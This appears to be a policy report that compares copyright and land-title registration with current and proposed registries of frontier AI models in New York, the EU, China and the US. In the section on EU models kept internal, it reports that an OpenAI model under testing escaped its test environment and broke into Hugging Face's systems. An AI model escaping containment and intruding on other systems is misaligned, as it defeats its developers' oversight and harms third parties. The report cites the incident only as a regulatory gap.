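# What the history of copyright and title registration suggests about registries for frontier AI models

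## What a registration formality is, and why frontier models might need one

Registration is the act of entering something on an official list, called a register. States keep registers of land, companies, cars, ships, pesticides, securities and people. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) defines registration as a formal requirement that a government agency know of a person, a property or a product before it can take part lawfully in a country's affairs. Several governments now apply a requirement of this kind to the developers of the largest AI models, and Hadfield and others have proposed full national registries. Copyright and title registries have long had to get people to file, decide whether to believe what they file, and deal with books and ships that cross borders, so their experience is evidence about how a registry of AI models would fare.

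A *registration formality* is a legal requirement to enter something in an official register, with a legal consequence for not doing so. The consequence may be a fine or a weaker position in court. The harshest is *forfeiture*, the loss of the right itself.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary for formalities comes from copyright law. *Copyright Formalities in the Internet Age* (van Gompel, 2013) lists copyright's traditional formalities as registration, renewal, recordation, deposit and notice.

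*Notice* is a mark on a published work that claims copyright, found in the opening pages of almost any book. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Notice* gives the pattern as the symbol ©, the year of first publication and the owner's name, as in "© 2017 John Doe". The publisher prints it and doesn't have to show it to any official. *Registration* means giving details of a thing to an official body, as a car owner does with the motor vehicle department to get a number plate. *Renewal* is a later filing that keeps a right or a registration in force, like the yearly payment that stops a car's registration from lapsing. *Deposit* means giving a public body a copy of the registered thing, as a publisher does when it sends a new book to the national library. *Recordation* means filing a document so that others can find it, as a couple do when they buy a house and file the signed deed with the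 county clerk. The clerk does not vouch for the deed's legal effect.

Van Gompel points out that a copyright notice records the facts as of the day of printing, so a book still carries its first owner's name long after that owner has sold the copyright. An office can correct a register, but only if somebody reports the change, and running the office costs money.

### Recording a deed and registering a title

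Recordation differs from *title registration*, in which the register entry itself establishes who owns the thing, usually with a state guarantee. Ireland runs both systems for land, and its land agency, Tailte Éireann, explains the difference. A search in the Registry of Deeds shows only that certain documents exist. The registry does not keep them, so the searcher must find and read them elsewhere to learn what they do. An owner who fails to file may lose priority to somebody who files a later document. The Land Registry keeps the original title papers and opens a page, called a folio, for the property. The state guarantees the title on the folio and must compensate anyone who loses money through the registry's mistake, so a buyer can rely on the folio without reading the old deeds.

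Recorded and registered land are also searched differently. In Massachusetts, the Norfolk County Registry of Deeds (2012) tells users that typing a name into the recorded-land index brings up every entry under that name. For registered land, the name leads to a certificate number, and the entries under that certificate are the ones that affect the property.

A deeds office accepts and dates a document but leaves later buyers and their lawyers to resolve any doubts about it. In *Registries*, the economist Benito Arruñada (2014) calls recorded titles "mere claims rather than rights". A title registrar, by contrast, must check that a filing does not violate anyone else's rights before accepting it. Copyright recordation in the United States resembles the deeds office. It is voluntary, and according to the U.S. Copyright Office it gives priority over conflicting transfers and provides "constructive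 notice", meaning the law treats the public as knowing what the recorded document states.

### Three jobs a register can do

An entry in a register can have three quite different legal effects, although most registers look the same to applicants, who fill in a form and pay a fee to get an entry.

A registration formality can create a private right or preserve one. Van Gompel calls a formality "constitutive" if no protection exists without it, and a "maintenance" formality if protection lapses without it. Copyright formalities mainly served these purposes, above all in the United States. Owners who didn't file lost protection, but the public benefited because their works passed into the public domain, where anyone could use them. The law thereby separated works whose owners wanted protection from works whose owners did not care.

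An entry can also prove a right to third parties. Suppose an agent sells goods without the owner's authority to an unsuspecting buyer. Arruñada argues that a judge who returns the goods to the owner makes all buyers nervous, while one who lets the buyer keep them does the same to all owners. For assets such as land, a reliable public register eases this conflict because owners can publish their claims and buyers can check them before paying. The register works only if judges trust its entries, so Arruñada treats judges, rather than the people who file, as its key users. Scholars who want copyright formalities back are similarly divided. Ginsburg's *With Untired Spirits and Formal Constancy* describes one camp that welcomes the loss of rights formalities can cause and another that wants the public record to show who owns what.

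The remaining function of registration is to inform the state about who is doing what. This *regulatory registration* neither creates nor proves a private right. Arruñada calls registers of this sort administrative, and his example is the cadastre, a list of landholdings that governments often use for planning. Most cadastres accept a person's claim to possess land without checking it, since the entry brings only obligations. Claims need more scrutiny in a register that confers rights. More important for this report, he says that entry in an administrative register has to be compulsory, whereas people will enter a rights register voluntarily because they gain from it.

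Frontier model registries mainly serve this last purpose. An author who registered a book under the old American rules was securing an asset, whereas a developer who registers a model gets scrutiny, paperwork and perhaps more regulation later, unless the law attaches some benefit to registration. An unregistered poem could enrich the public domain, but an unregistered frontier model leaves a gap in the government's knowledge, possibly about the model officials most needed to know about. People also have reason to claim land or copyrights that are not theirs, but few companies will falsely claim a model that the state wants to supervise, so the errors to expect are omission and understatement.

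### Frontier models and training compute

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. Developers produce one in a *training run*, in which a large cluster of computers processes data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. For scale, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) cites GPT-3, an OpenAI model family with up to 175 billion parameters and a training dataset of 499 billion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

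*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Laws and proposals commonly set their thresholds at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would need a little over three years to reach 10^26. Compute appeals to lawmakers because it roughly tracks capability and developers can calculate it from the hardware and the length of the run. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training becomes more efficient. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight or nine months. At the faster rate, it falls to an eighth in two years.

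### The case for a registry

Hadfield has written or co-written three versions of the proposal for a national registry. The first, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), is a short commentary written with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Tim O'Reilly, who runs a technology publishing company. The 2024 version is a detailed design, and Hadfield's 2026 article supplies the theory.

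The 2023 argument starts with how little policymakers knew about the largest models. They knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose, and the companies could only guess at what their competitors were building. Governments could not tell who was training more powerful systems or who would get access to them, which made it hard to enforce even existing law on export controls or biological weapons. Hadfield and colleagues also made an argument about legitimacy, that decisions about how fast such a technology spreads and what tests should come first should not be left solely to executives who answer to shareholders.

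They also expected registration to show which developers to investigate, since scrupulous companies would register and the rest would evade it. This is the weaker part of the case, because someone can notice that a model is missing from the register only if they already know it exists from another source, such as customers or informants.

By 2026 Hadfield had put the argument under one word, *legibility*. She takes it from the political scientist James Scott, who used it for the ways in which states made land and people visible to their officials. A tax collector needs a map of plots with a name against each, in place of the local knowledge of who grazes what and when. Legal surnames served a similar purpose. Earlier AI systems were legible enough, on her account, because an identifiable bank or hospital used each one for a narrow task. She gives three reasons why frontier models are not:

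- They are general-purpose, so regulating each use separately leaves the underlying technology unexamined.
- Nobody has a scientific account of why they work or which capabilities will emerge as they grow.
- Private companies build them behind trade secrecy. Regulators can buy a car and crash it, and a patent discloses how an invention works, but outsiders cannot reproduce a frontier training run.

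Registration is best at addressing secrecy. A filing gives the state what a company knows, but much of what governments want to know about these models is, by Hadfield's own account, unknown even to the companies that build them. She would reply that a registry lets the state begin to learn, because staff who see filings from every developer get a view of the whole field that no single company has, and their office could become what she calls the "seed crystal" of a later regulator. That hope is reasonable, but it depends more on the quality of the staff than on the law. Scott's book is mostly about official schemes that failed, often because officials relied on simplified descriptions that left out what mattered, and a list of parameter counts could fail in the same way.

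### What developers would file

The registration threshold follows from the legibility argument. The 2023 commentary put it slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. Hadfield explains that the threshold was meant to mark where the state's knowledge ends, not where danger begins. McKernon and colleagues proposed numerical criteria, under which a model would qualify if its training used at least 10^26 FLOP or 10^14 tokens, or if it had 10^12 parameters active in use. The threshold would drop to 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data from high-risk fields such as biology or cyber-attack, or shown to make harm in those fields easier.

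Developers would register before releasing a model to the public, group similar versions into families, and confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

| Subject | What the developer reports | What stays out, or how exact it must be |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact; release date and status of each version | Revenue, ownership and major clients are optional extras |
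| Openness | Licence; whether users can get the parameters, training data or source code | |
| Size | Total parameters and average number active in use | Total within 10% |
| Training compute | FLOP for the first training and all later retraining | Within 10% |
| Training data | Number of tokens; types of data, chosen from a list | Tokens within 5%; no sources or copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, main innovations, number and kinds of layers | Too little detail to copy the model |
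| Hardware | Total capacity of the computing clusters; cloud provider, if any | No locations or full inventories |
| Security | Measures protecting the parameters, data and code | |
| Evaluations | Methods and results of tests the developer has run | No particular test is compulsory |
| Functions | Main purpose and major alternative uses, in plain language | |
| Monitoring | Safety indicators watched after release, and what triggers a response | No direct government monitoring |

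The right-hand column shows how much the design depends on what companies will tolerate. McKernon and colleagues leave out the sources of training data partly because they expect that demanding them would provoke major resistance and delay the registry. The 2023 commentary had already ruled out depositing the model or its data files with the government.

None of the three versions sets a standard that a model must meet. A developer complies by filing, even if it reports alarming test results or says it ran no tests. McKernon and colleagues defend this by arguing that the science of testing AI models is too immature to support binding standards or licences, and that a registry should first build the knowledge needed for such rules. The filings would be confidential, as tax returns are, and the public could check only whether a given model is registered. Confidentiality protects trade secrets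 and keeps hazardous details from people who would misuse them. But it also removes a safeguard that land registers have, because a neighbour or rival claimant who sees a false entry there has good reason to contest it.

The filing duty is backed by fines and a ban on using unregistered models. Business customers would help enforce the ban by checking the register, so suspending an entry would work as what Hadfield calls an "off-switch". The ban complicates the claim that registration is mere disclosure. If nobody may use a model without an entry, and officials can suspend the entry, the registry has some of the force of a licence, without published criteria for losing it. It also partly resembles the registers that create rights, because the developer gains something by filing. But the developer gains permission to sell the model, not ownership, which it has even without registering.

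### Three tests

A registry like this has to pass three tests, and the history of older registers is relevant to each. One is *compliance*, which means that the developers covered by the law file on time for every model it covers. McKernon and colleagues concede that developers have real reasons not to register, including the time it takes and the prospect of further regulation.

A register provides *useful information* if its entries let officials do something they otherwise could not. Even a complete register can fail to do this if the entries are false or out of date, or if the people who receive them cannot understand them.

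The last test is whether the formality would survive *harmonization*, the process by which a treaty, trade agreement or higher law brings the rules of different countries or states into line. The 2024 design allows for this through common reporting standards and the possibility that one country would recognize another's registrations. Copyright formalities fared worse under harmonization. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, forbids formalities that affect the enjoyment or exercise of foreign authors' rights, though van Gompel shows that it still permits those that only supply evidence. A model registry creates no private right for such a rule to protect, so any pressure to abolish it would have to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from developers who object to filing the same facts in many places.

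## The registers of AI models and developers now in law

None of the registers now in law follows the design that Hadfield and McKernon's group proposed. New York is about to start a list of developers. The European Union requires developers to notify it of individual models, and it will also keep a database of AI systems used in sensitive fields such as hiring. China has kept registers the longest, but they cover services offered to the public, regardless of model size. The United States required developers to report very large training runs to the federal government until President Trump revoked the rule in January 2025.

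### New York's list of developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The amendments bring the act into line with California's frontier AI law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. But the final act has a register, which California's law lacks.

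Section 1428 of the state's General Business Law requires "large frontier developers" to register. According to IRMI, a publisher of reference material on insurance and risk, the act's threshold for a frontier model is more than 10^26 operations of training compute. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the revenue test for a large developer at over $500 million a year. A young company that trains such a model with investors' money and has little revenue therefore does not have to register. Like all frontier developers, it must still report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

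The text of the section, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. Because the bar covers development, a company training a model in the state must file before it has anything to release. The statement itself is short. It must give:

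- the developer's identity, every name it does business under, its main address and the address of each New York office;
- its owners;
- a main contact and two substitutes, to take questions from the office or other parts of government.

The ownership rule depends on whether the company is publicly traded. A private company must name everyone who holds at least five percent of it or did so in the previous five years. A public company must name only holders of at least fifty percent, and most large public companies have none. A developer that goes public may therefore go from naming several investors to naming none.

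New York requires more than McKernon and colleagues proposed only on ownership, which they left optional. Otherwise the statement covers only the first row of their design, the developer's identity and contacts. Section 1428 does not require the developer to name its models or report training compute, data or test results. Officials can use the register to find out whom to call after an incident, but not how many frontier models a company has or when it began training another.

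That could change without a new statute. The statement must contain whatever the supervising office requires, and the act lets the office make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. The office could probably use such a rule to add questions about models.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the reported facts change materially or if "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". It does not have to refile when it trains a new model. The transfer rule fits oddly with the rest of the section, because the statement never had to mention the model being sold.

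The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, leaving out their contact details. That exception would be unnecessary if the list contained only company names, so the office may be free to publish ownership too. Anyone who knows that a company has trained a frontier model can use even a list of names alone to check whether the company has filed.

A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus any unpaid contribution to the office's costs. The same daily penalty applies to failing to correct false information. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue threshold for a large developer. Chip Dispatch lists fines of $1 million, and $3 million for repeat violations, alongside the registration deadline, but those figures come from a different part of the act. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General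 Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they are caps on what the attorney general can win in court for violations such as missing reports or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The supervising office itself imposes the penalties for disclosure and assessment violations.

The office, DIGIT (Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, so there is no compliance record to judge yet. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported that appointment on 21 September, seven weeks before the portal opened. In New York, the registry staff that Hadfield hopes will grow into a capable regulator are therefore starting from almost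 nothing. The funding is more secure because registered developers split the office's operating costs, which also gives each of them a small financial reason to want its rivals registered.

### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and creates no register. Large developers must publish a safety framework on their websites and a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives the state some information about risk that New York's disclosure statement does not cover. But without an official list of the developers that should report, officials have no simple way to spot one that sends nothing.

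Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in 2027, requires disclosure, risk assessment and a yearly outside audit. It too seems to require no registration. A developer active in all three states would publish much the same safety documents for each and file a separate statement in New York, unless federal law overrides the state rules first.

### The European Union's notification of models

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes nearer to a register of frontier models. It treats a general-purpose model as presenting "systemic risk" if the model has high-impact capabilities, which it is presumed to have once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of New York's threshold. The computer imagined earlier would reach 10^25 FLOP in about four months. The act has no revenue test, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act, shows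 that the act covers companies placing models on the EU market wherever they are based.

The European Commission's *Article 52* (2026) requires the developer to notify the Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that it will be met. A company that has calculated the size of a planned training run can know this well before the run ends. The notification must include the information needed to show that the condition is met, which in practice means a calculation of training compute.

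The developer may argue at the same time that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its classification. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, after an alert from its scientific panel, or when it discovers a model that its developer did not report. The developer of a designated model must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment and must give new reasons.

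The Commission can therefore list a model even if its developer stays silent, which New York's office cannot do under section 1428. The developer then has duties that include testing the model for dangerous behaviour, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft. Because developers can argue for an exemption, the file may also contain some reasoning about risk. But developers have little reason to notify the Commission early, since doing so brings heavier regulation and no benefit.

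Models kept inside a company may fall outside the procedure. 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business news site, notes that the act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. The commentary's example is an OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was still testing the model internally and did not intend to release it. The commentary considers it open to interpretation whether the EU's duties covered the model. The early notification date helps when a developer plans to sell the model it is training, but it may do nothing about a model kept for the developer's own use.

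Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, relays a report from September 2026 that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU. A current public list would have answered at least part of that question.

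Any such list ought to be growing, since Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Commission had meanwhile postponed some of the work on classification. Bertuzzi described an internal document that moved the criteria for designating models down the list of priorities for the year (*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so even a well-kept list could be missing older ones.

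The Commission does not depend on notifications alone. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to the Chinese commentary, there were more than thirty recipients, and the Commission did not publish their names. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers before the office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. This suggests that the office has its own working list, even if the public cannot see it.

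The office has also set up a complaint tool, a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. These may be more useful than the notification form for finding unreported models.

The EU's penalties are far heavier than New York's. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a model provider up to three percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and in September a spokesman said it could recall models in extreme cases.

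### The European Union's database of high-risk systems

The AI Act also creates a public database, separate from the list of models, for AI *systems*. These are products built for uses the act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. Companies register their systems before putting them on the market, and public authorities that use such systems also register. Entries for policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. A frontier model would appear in the database only indirectly, as a component of a registered system such as hiring software.

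The EU's original act required a company to register a system in the database even if the company considered it exempt because it does only a narrow or preparatory task in a listed field. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the database by ending this requirement, as part of a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) shows the proposed changes on the text of the act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, rejected that part of the proposal, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a legal briefing, reports that the final agreement restored the requirement.

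The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplifies the registration of exempt systems, although its preamble calls this registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The regulation deletes two items: a short summary of the company's grounds for treating the system as exempt, and the list of member states where the system is on sale.

The entry will still name the company, the system, its purpose and the exemption the company relies on. The company must also keep its full assessment and give it to national authorities on request. But a competitor, journalist or rejected job applicant who looks up the system will find no reasons for the claimed exemption, and so will have much less to contest. National officials will also find it harder to tell which exempt systems are on sale in their own country.

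Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks digital regulation, records that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postpone the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The registration article is in another part of the act, and the amendments did not change its date, so on a literal reading the duty to register already applies. But a company can hardly register a system as high-risk, or as exempt, before the definition takes effect, so the sensible reading is that the first entries are due in December 2027. From then on, a provider that fails to register a high-risk system risks a fine of up to €15 million or three percent of turnover.

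### China's filings for algorithms and generative AI

China has run registers of this general kind since 2022. The first grew out of rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, articles or products a user sees next. It has no compute threshold and applies to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", a phrase broad enough to cover most large platforms where people read or share things.

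A company must file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, within ten working days of launching the service. The company reports its name, the form of the service, the field it operates in, the type of algorithm, an assessment of the algorithm's security and the text it proposes to make public. The regulator then has thirty working days to accept a complete filing and issue a number. If the filed details change, the company must update them within ten working days, a much shorter interval than New York's two years. In January 2023 China extended the filing requirement to services that generate or alter images, sound and text.

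*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Sheehan and Du (2022), reports that companies had to give the regulator information about their algorithms' training data and security risks. The public received a limited version that briefly described what each algorithm was for and how it worked. The first public batch, in August 2022, covered thirty algorithms from some of the country's best-known platforms. An outsider could use those entries to establish that a company used an algorithm for a given purpose, but not to check whether the algorithm was safe.

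China added a second, more demanding procedure in 2023, when it adopted rules for generative AI services such as chatbots. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must now undergo a security assessment and complete its filing before opening the service to the public. For this assessment, under guidance that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, the provider's staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They also prepare at least 2,000 test questions and put a sample of them to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must pass. The list of risks starts with content that violates "core socialist values" and also includes discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers.

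This procedure works much like a licence, although the Chinese word for it means putting something on record. Officials examine the material and can hold up a launch, so they know more about a filed service than New York or Brussels will learn from their forms. But much of what they know concerns the output the public will see. The rules don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to people in China, so a laboratory could train its most capable system and use it internally without filing.

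Each public entry for generative AI gives only the name of the model or service, the company, the province and the date of filing. The regulator counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Local offices keep a simpler register for applications built on a model that someone else has already filed, and it held 105 entries at the end of 2024. These totals are a poor measure of frontier development, because a modest customer-service chatbot and a leading laboratory's main model each count as one entry.

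Since April 2024 the regulator has required something like a copyright notice. Generative AI applications must prominently show users the name and filing number of the model they rely on. A user or app store can look up the number, and an application without one is easy to notice. None of the Western schemes has a similar requirement.

The fines are small. Under the algorithm rules, a company that ignores a warning risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) and an order to stop updating its service. The greater threat to a generative AI provider is that the authorities can order it to suspend its service, which would cut off its access to the Chinese public.

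### The American reporting duty that lapsed

The United States came closest to registering training runs. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from companies developing the largest models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

A company that was developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the Department of Commerce about its current and planned training and how it protected that work from theft and sabotage. It also had to report who owned and possessed the model's weights, or parameters, and the results of its safety testing. Because the reports covered plans, officials could have learned of a model before it existed.

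Under the order's second reporting duty, anyone who acquired or operated a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total capacity. This was arguably the order's best idea, because officials could have compared the two sets of reports to find some omissions. If a cluster was big enough for a frontier training run but neither its owner nor its customers had reported one, officials would have had a reason to ask questions.

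The scheme had little time to work. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to require reports. In September the department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report quarterly, including on activities planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, before the rule became final. The reports were confidential and produced no public list, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or useful they were. The Defense Production Act allows fines of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for deliberately refusing to provide information.

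The federal requirement began and ended quickly because it rested on an executive order, which one president can issue and the next can cancel without a vote in Congress. New York's register and the EU's notification duty rest on legislation, which is harder to undo.

### The registers compared

To see how the registers differ, suppose a large American developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, uses it internally for six months, and then releases it as a chatbot in New York, Europe and China.

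Under the lapsed federal order, the company would have reported the model while still planning the training. In New York it would file nothing new if its company statement was current. In Europe it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass 10^25 operations, though it might argue that the duty did not apply while the model was only used internally. In China it would file shortly before the chatbot opened to the public. The model's name would appear on a public register in China and, once the Commission publishes its list, in Europe. None of the three existing registers would clearly require an entry during the six months of internal use.

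| Register | Who files | What triggers the duty | What they file | Who can read it | Cost of failure | Filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428 (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Developing, deploying or operating a model above 10^26 operations in the state | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | Public list of developers; the rest goes to the office | $1,000 a day | Portal open since 10 November 2026; deadline still ahead |
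| EU, Article 52 | Providers of general-purpose models | Meeting the systemic-risk condition, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or knowing the model will meet it | Evidence that the model meets the condition; any argument for exemption | The Commission; the public is due a list of models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; market restrictions | No confirmed public count |
| EU high-risk database | Providers of listed AI systems; public bodies that use them | Placing a system on the market, including one the provider considers exempt | Company, system, purpose, status; for exempt systems, the exemption relied on | Mostly public; policing and migration entries closed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for high-risk systems | First entries probably due December 2027 |
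| China, algorithm filing (since 2022) | Platforms able to influence public opinion | Launching the service | Type and use of algorithm, data, security self-assessment | Regulator; short public summary | Up to 100,000 yuan; order to stop updates | 30 in the first batch, August 2022 |
| China, generative AI filing (since 2023) | Providers of public generative AI services | Before opening the service to the public in China | Security assessment, including checks of training data and answers | Regulator; public list of names, companies and dates | Suspension of the service | 346 by March 2025 |
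| United States, Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Developers of very large models; owners of very large clusters | Training, or planning to train, above 10^26 operations; acquiring a cluster | Training plans, security, control of weights, test results; cluster location and capacity | Federal government only | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | No public count |

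## Deciding what must be registered, and when

A register needs a countable unit and a datable event that triggers registration. New York registers companies, the EU models and China services, so the three could record different numbers of entries, on different dates, for the same laboratory. American legislators and courts also had to settle on a unit and an event for copyright, and they changed both several times.

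### What counted as a work

The first federal copyright act, passed in 1790, covered maps, charts and books. Congress added prints in 1802, musical compositions in 1831, photographs in 1865, and paintings and statues in 1870. It was slow to add new kinds of work (photography was about 25 years old by 1865), so people tried to protect them under existing categories. The Copyright Office did the same in 1964, when it began to register computer programs as a kind of book, although Congress had mostly given up on lists by then. The Copyright Act of 1909 covered "all the writings of an author" and kept eleven classes only for administration. Putting a work in the wrong class did not harm the copyright.

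Publications that kept changing were harder to handle. In 1829 a federal court in New York refused copyright to a newspaper of market prices. The judge thought it too "fluctuating and fugitive" to count as a work of learning, and added that nobody could reasonably go through the filing steps for something so short-lived. The Copyright Office now reduces that burden by letting a publisher register a month of a daily newspaper in one application.

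An owner could also register the wrong unit. Oliver Wendell Holmes published *The Autocrat of the Breakfast-Table* in twelve magazine instalments in 1857 and 1858 without any copyright formalities, then registered the whole as a book. In 1899 the Supreme Court looked at each instalment rather than the book as a whole, and held that the instalments had already put the text in the public domain.

The rules for a new edition depended on how much had changed. From 1870 owners had to send the Library of Congress a copy of any later edition with "substantial changes", and the 1909 act treated a work republished with new matter as a new work. The new copyright covered only the additions, and the old one kept its own term, so a reader might need two entries to learn the status of one book.

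The American AI laws use almost the same test. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final wording of the RAISE Act's definitions, requires a developer to publish a report for each new frontier model and each "substantially modified version" of an old one. But each large developer decides when a change is substantial and explains how in its safety framework.

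### When a work was published

Publication was the most important event in American copyright. Under the 1790 act, an author recorded the title with a court clerk before publishing. Filing was cheap, and clerks sometimes recorded titles of books that never appeared. Within six months after publication, the author also delivered a copy to the Secretary of State, and that copy established what the book contained.

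Until 1978, state law generally protected a work without any filing for as long as it stayed unpublished. Publication ended that protection and made the federal formalities apply, and an author who published without a copyright notice could lose all protection. Judges softened this rule by applying it only to a *general publication*, which made copies available to the general public. They exempted a *limited publication*, which gave the work to a selected group for a limited purpose, with no right to copy it or pass it on.

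The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences benefited from the distinction. It handed out Oscar statuettes without a copyright notice from 1929 to 1941, but in 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that this was a limited publication, because the Academy chose the winners and gave them no right to distribute copies.

*Estate of Martin Luther King v. CBS* (1999) took the idea much further. King gave his "I Have a Dream" speech in August 1963 to about 200,000 people, with live radio and television coverage, and his organization gave reporters the text in advance. CBS later used long extracts in a documentary without permission. When the estate sued, the trial court ruled for CBS because it considered so public a speech a general publication. The appeals court reversed, holding that a performance is not a publication, however large the audience, and that giving copies to reporters for news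 coverage was only a limited publication. A general publication required either distributing copies to the public or displaying the work so that anyone could freely copy it. The court sent the case back, and the parties settled.

So a speech that millions had heard could count as unpublished. The result makes sense only because treating the speech as published would have taken the copyright away. It shows how far judges will stretch the definition of an event when they dislike the penalty attached to it.

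Congress eventually stopped relying on publication to start copyright. Sprigman's *Reform(aliz)ing Copyright* (2004) describes the change from a "conditional" system, in which copyright depended on formalities, to one in which it arises automatically when the author fixes the work, for instance by writing it down. Fixation suits a right that needs no filing, but it would be a poor trigger for an AI registry because developers save many copies of a model's parameters during training, and each save would trigger registration.

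### Which unit to count in AI

A registry could count training runs, models, families of models or developers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) come close to counting training runs. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the first stage, in which it learns general abilities from a huge body of data. Whatever the same company does to the model afterwards, before or after release, it still counts as the same model.

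The company therefore notifies once, which saves paperwork but can leave a large jump in ability unrecorded. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by a research group that tracks AI development, counts the two as one model, and the guidelines would probably do the same. A registry meant to show officials what models can do would need a separate entry for R1.

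Registering every version of a model would create the same problem as registering every issue of a newspaper, because developers may update a model many times a year. McKernon and colleagues propose grouping models into families, so that a developer would need to keep full details only for the most capable model on each measurable dimension. This resembles the monthly newspaper filing, and the family is probably the best model-based unit. However, officials would have to be able to tell when a company has put a quite different model into an old family.

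### Which event to date

The earliest event that could trigger registration is the decision to train. Under the guidelines, a company should estimate its total training compute before the large run starts, and an estimate above the EU threshold starts the two-week period for notification. New York and California also go by planned compute, so a company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. An early date gives officials time to prepare, but plans change and outsiders cannot see them. A registry could borrow the two filings of the 1790 act, with a short notice before training and a full entry once the model exists.

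A registry could instead require registration only when the count passes the threshold. That moment is precisely defined in theory, but it comes in the middle of a training run, and only the company can observe it.

A later release to a limited group may not count as deployment. California and New York define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, but they exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating it. This exclusion is very close to copyright's doctrine of limited publication, which concerned sharing a work with selected recipients for a restricted purpose. The exclusion is sensible, since a developer that had to publish its report before showing the model to outside testers would have a reason to avoid them. Disputes will arise over mixed cases, such as a three-month preview for paying customers who also send in bug reports.

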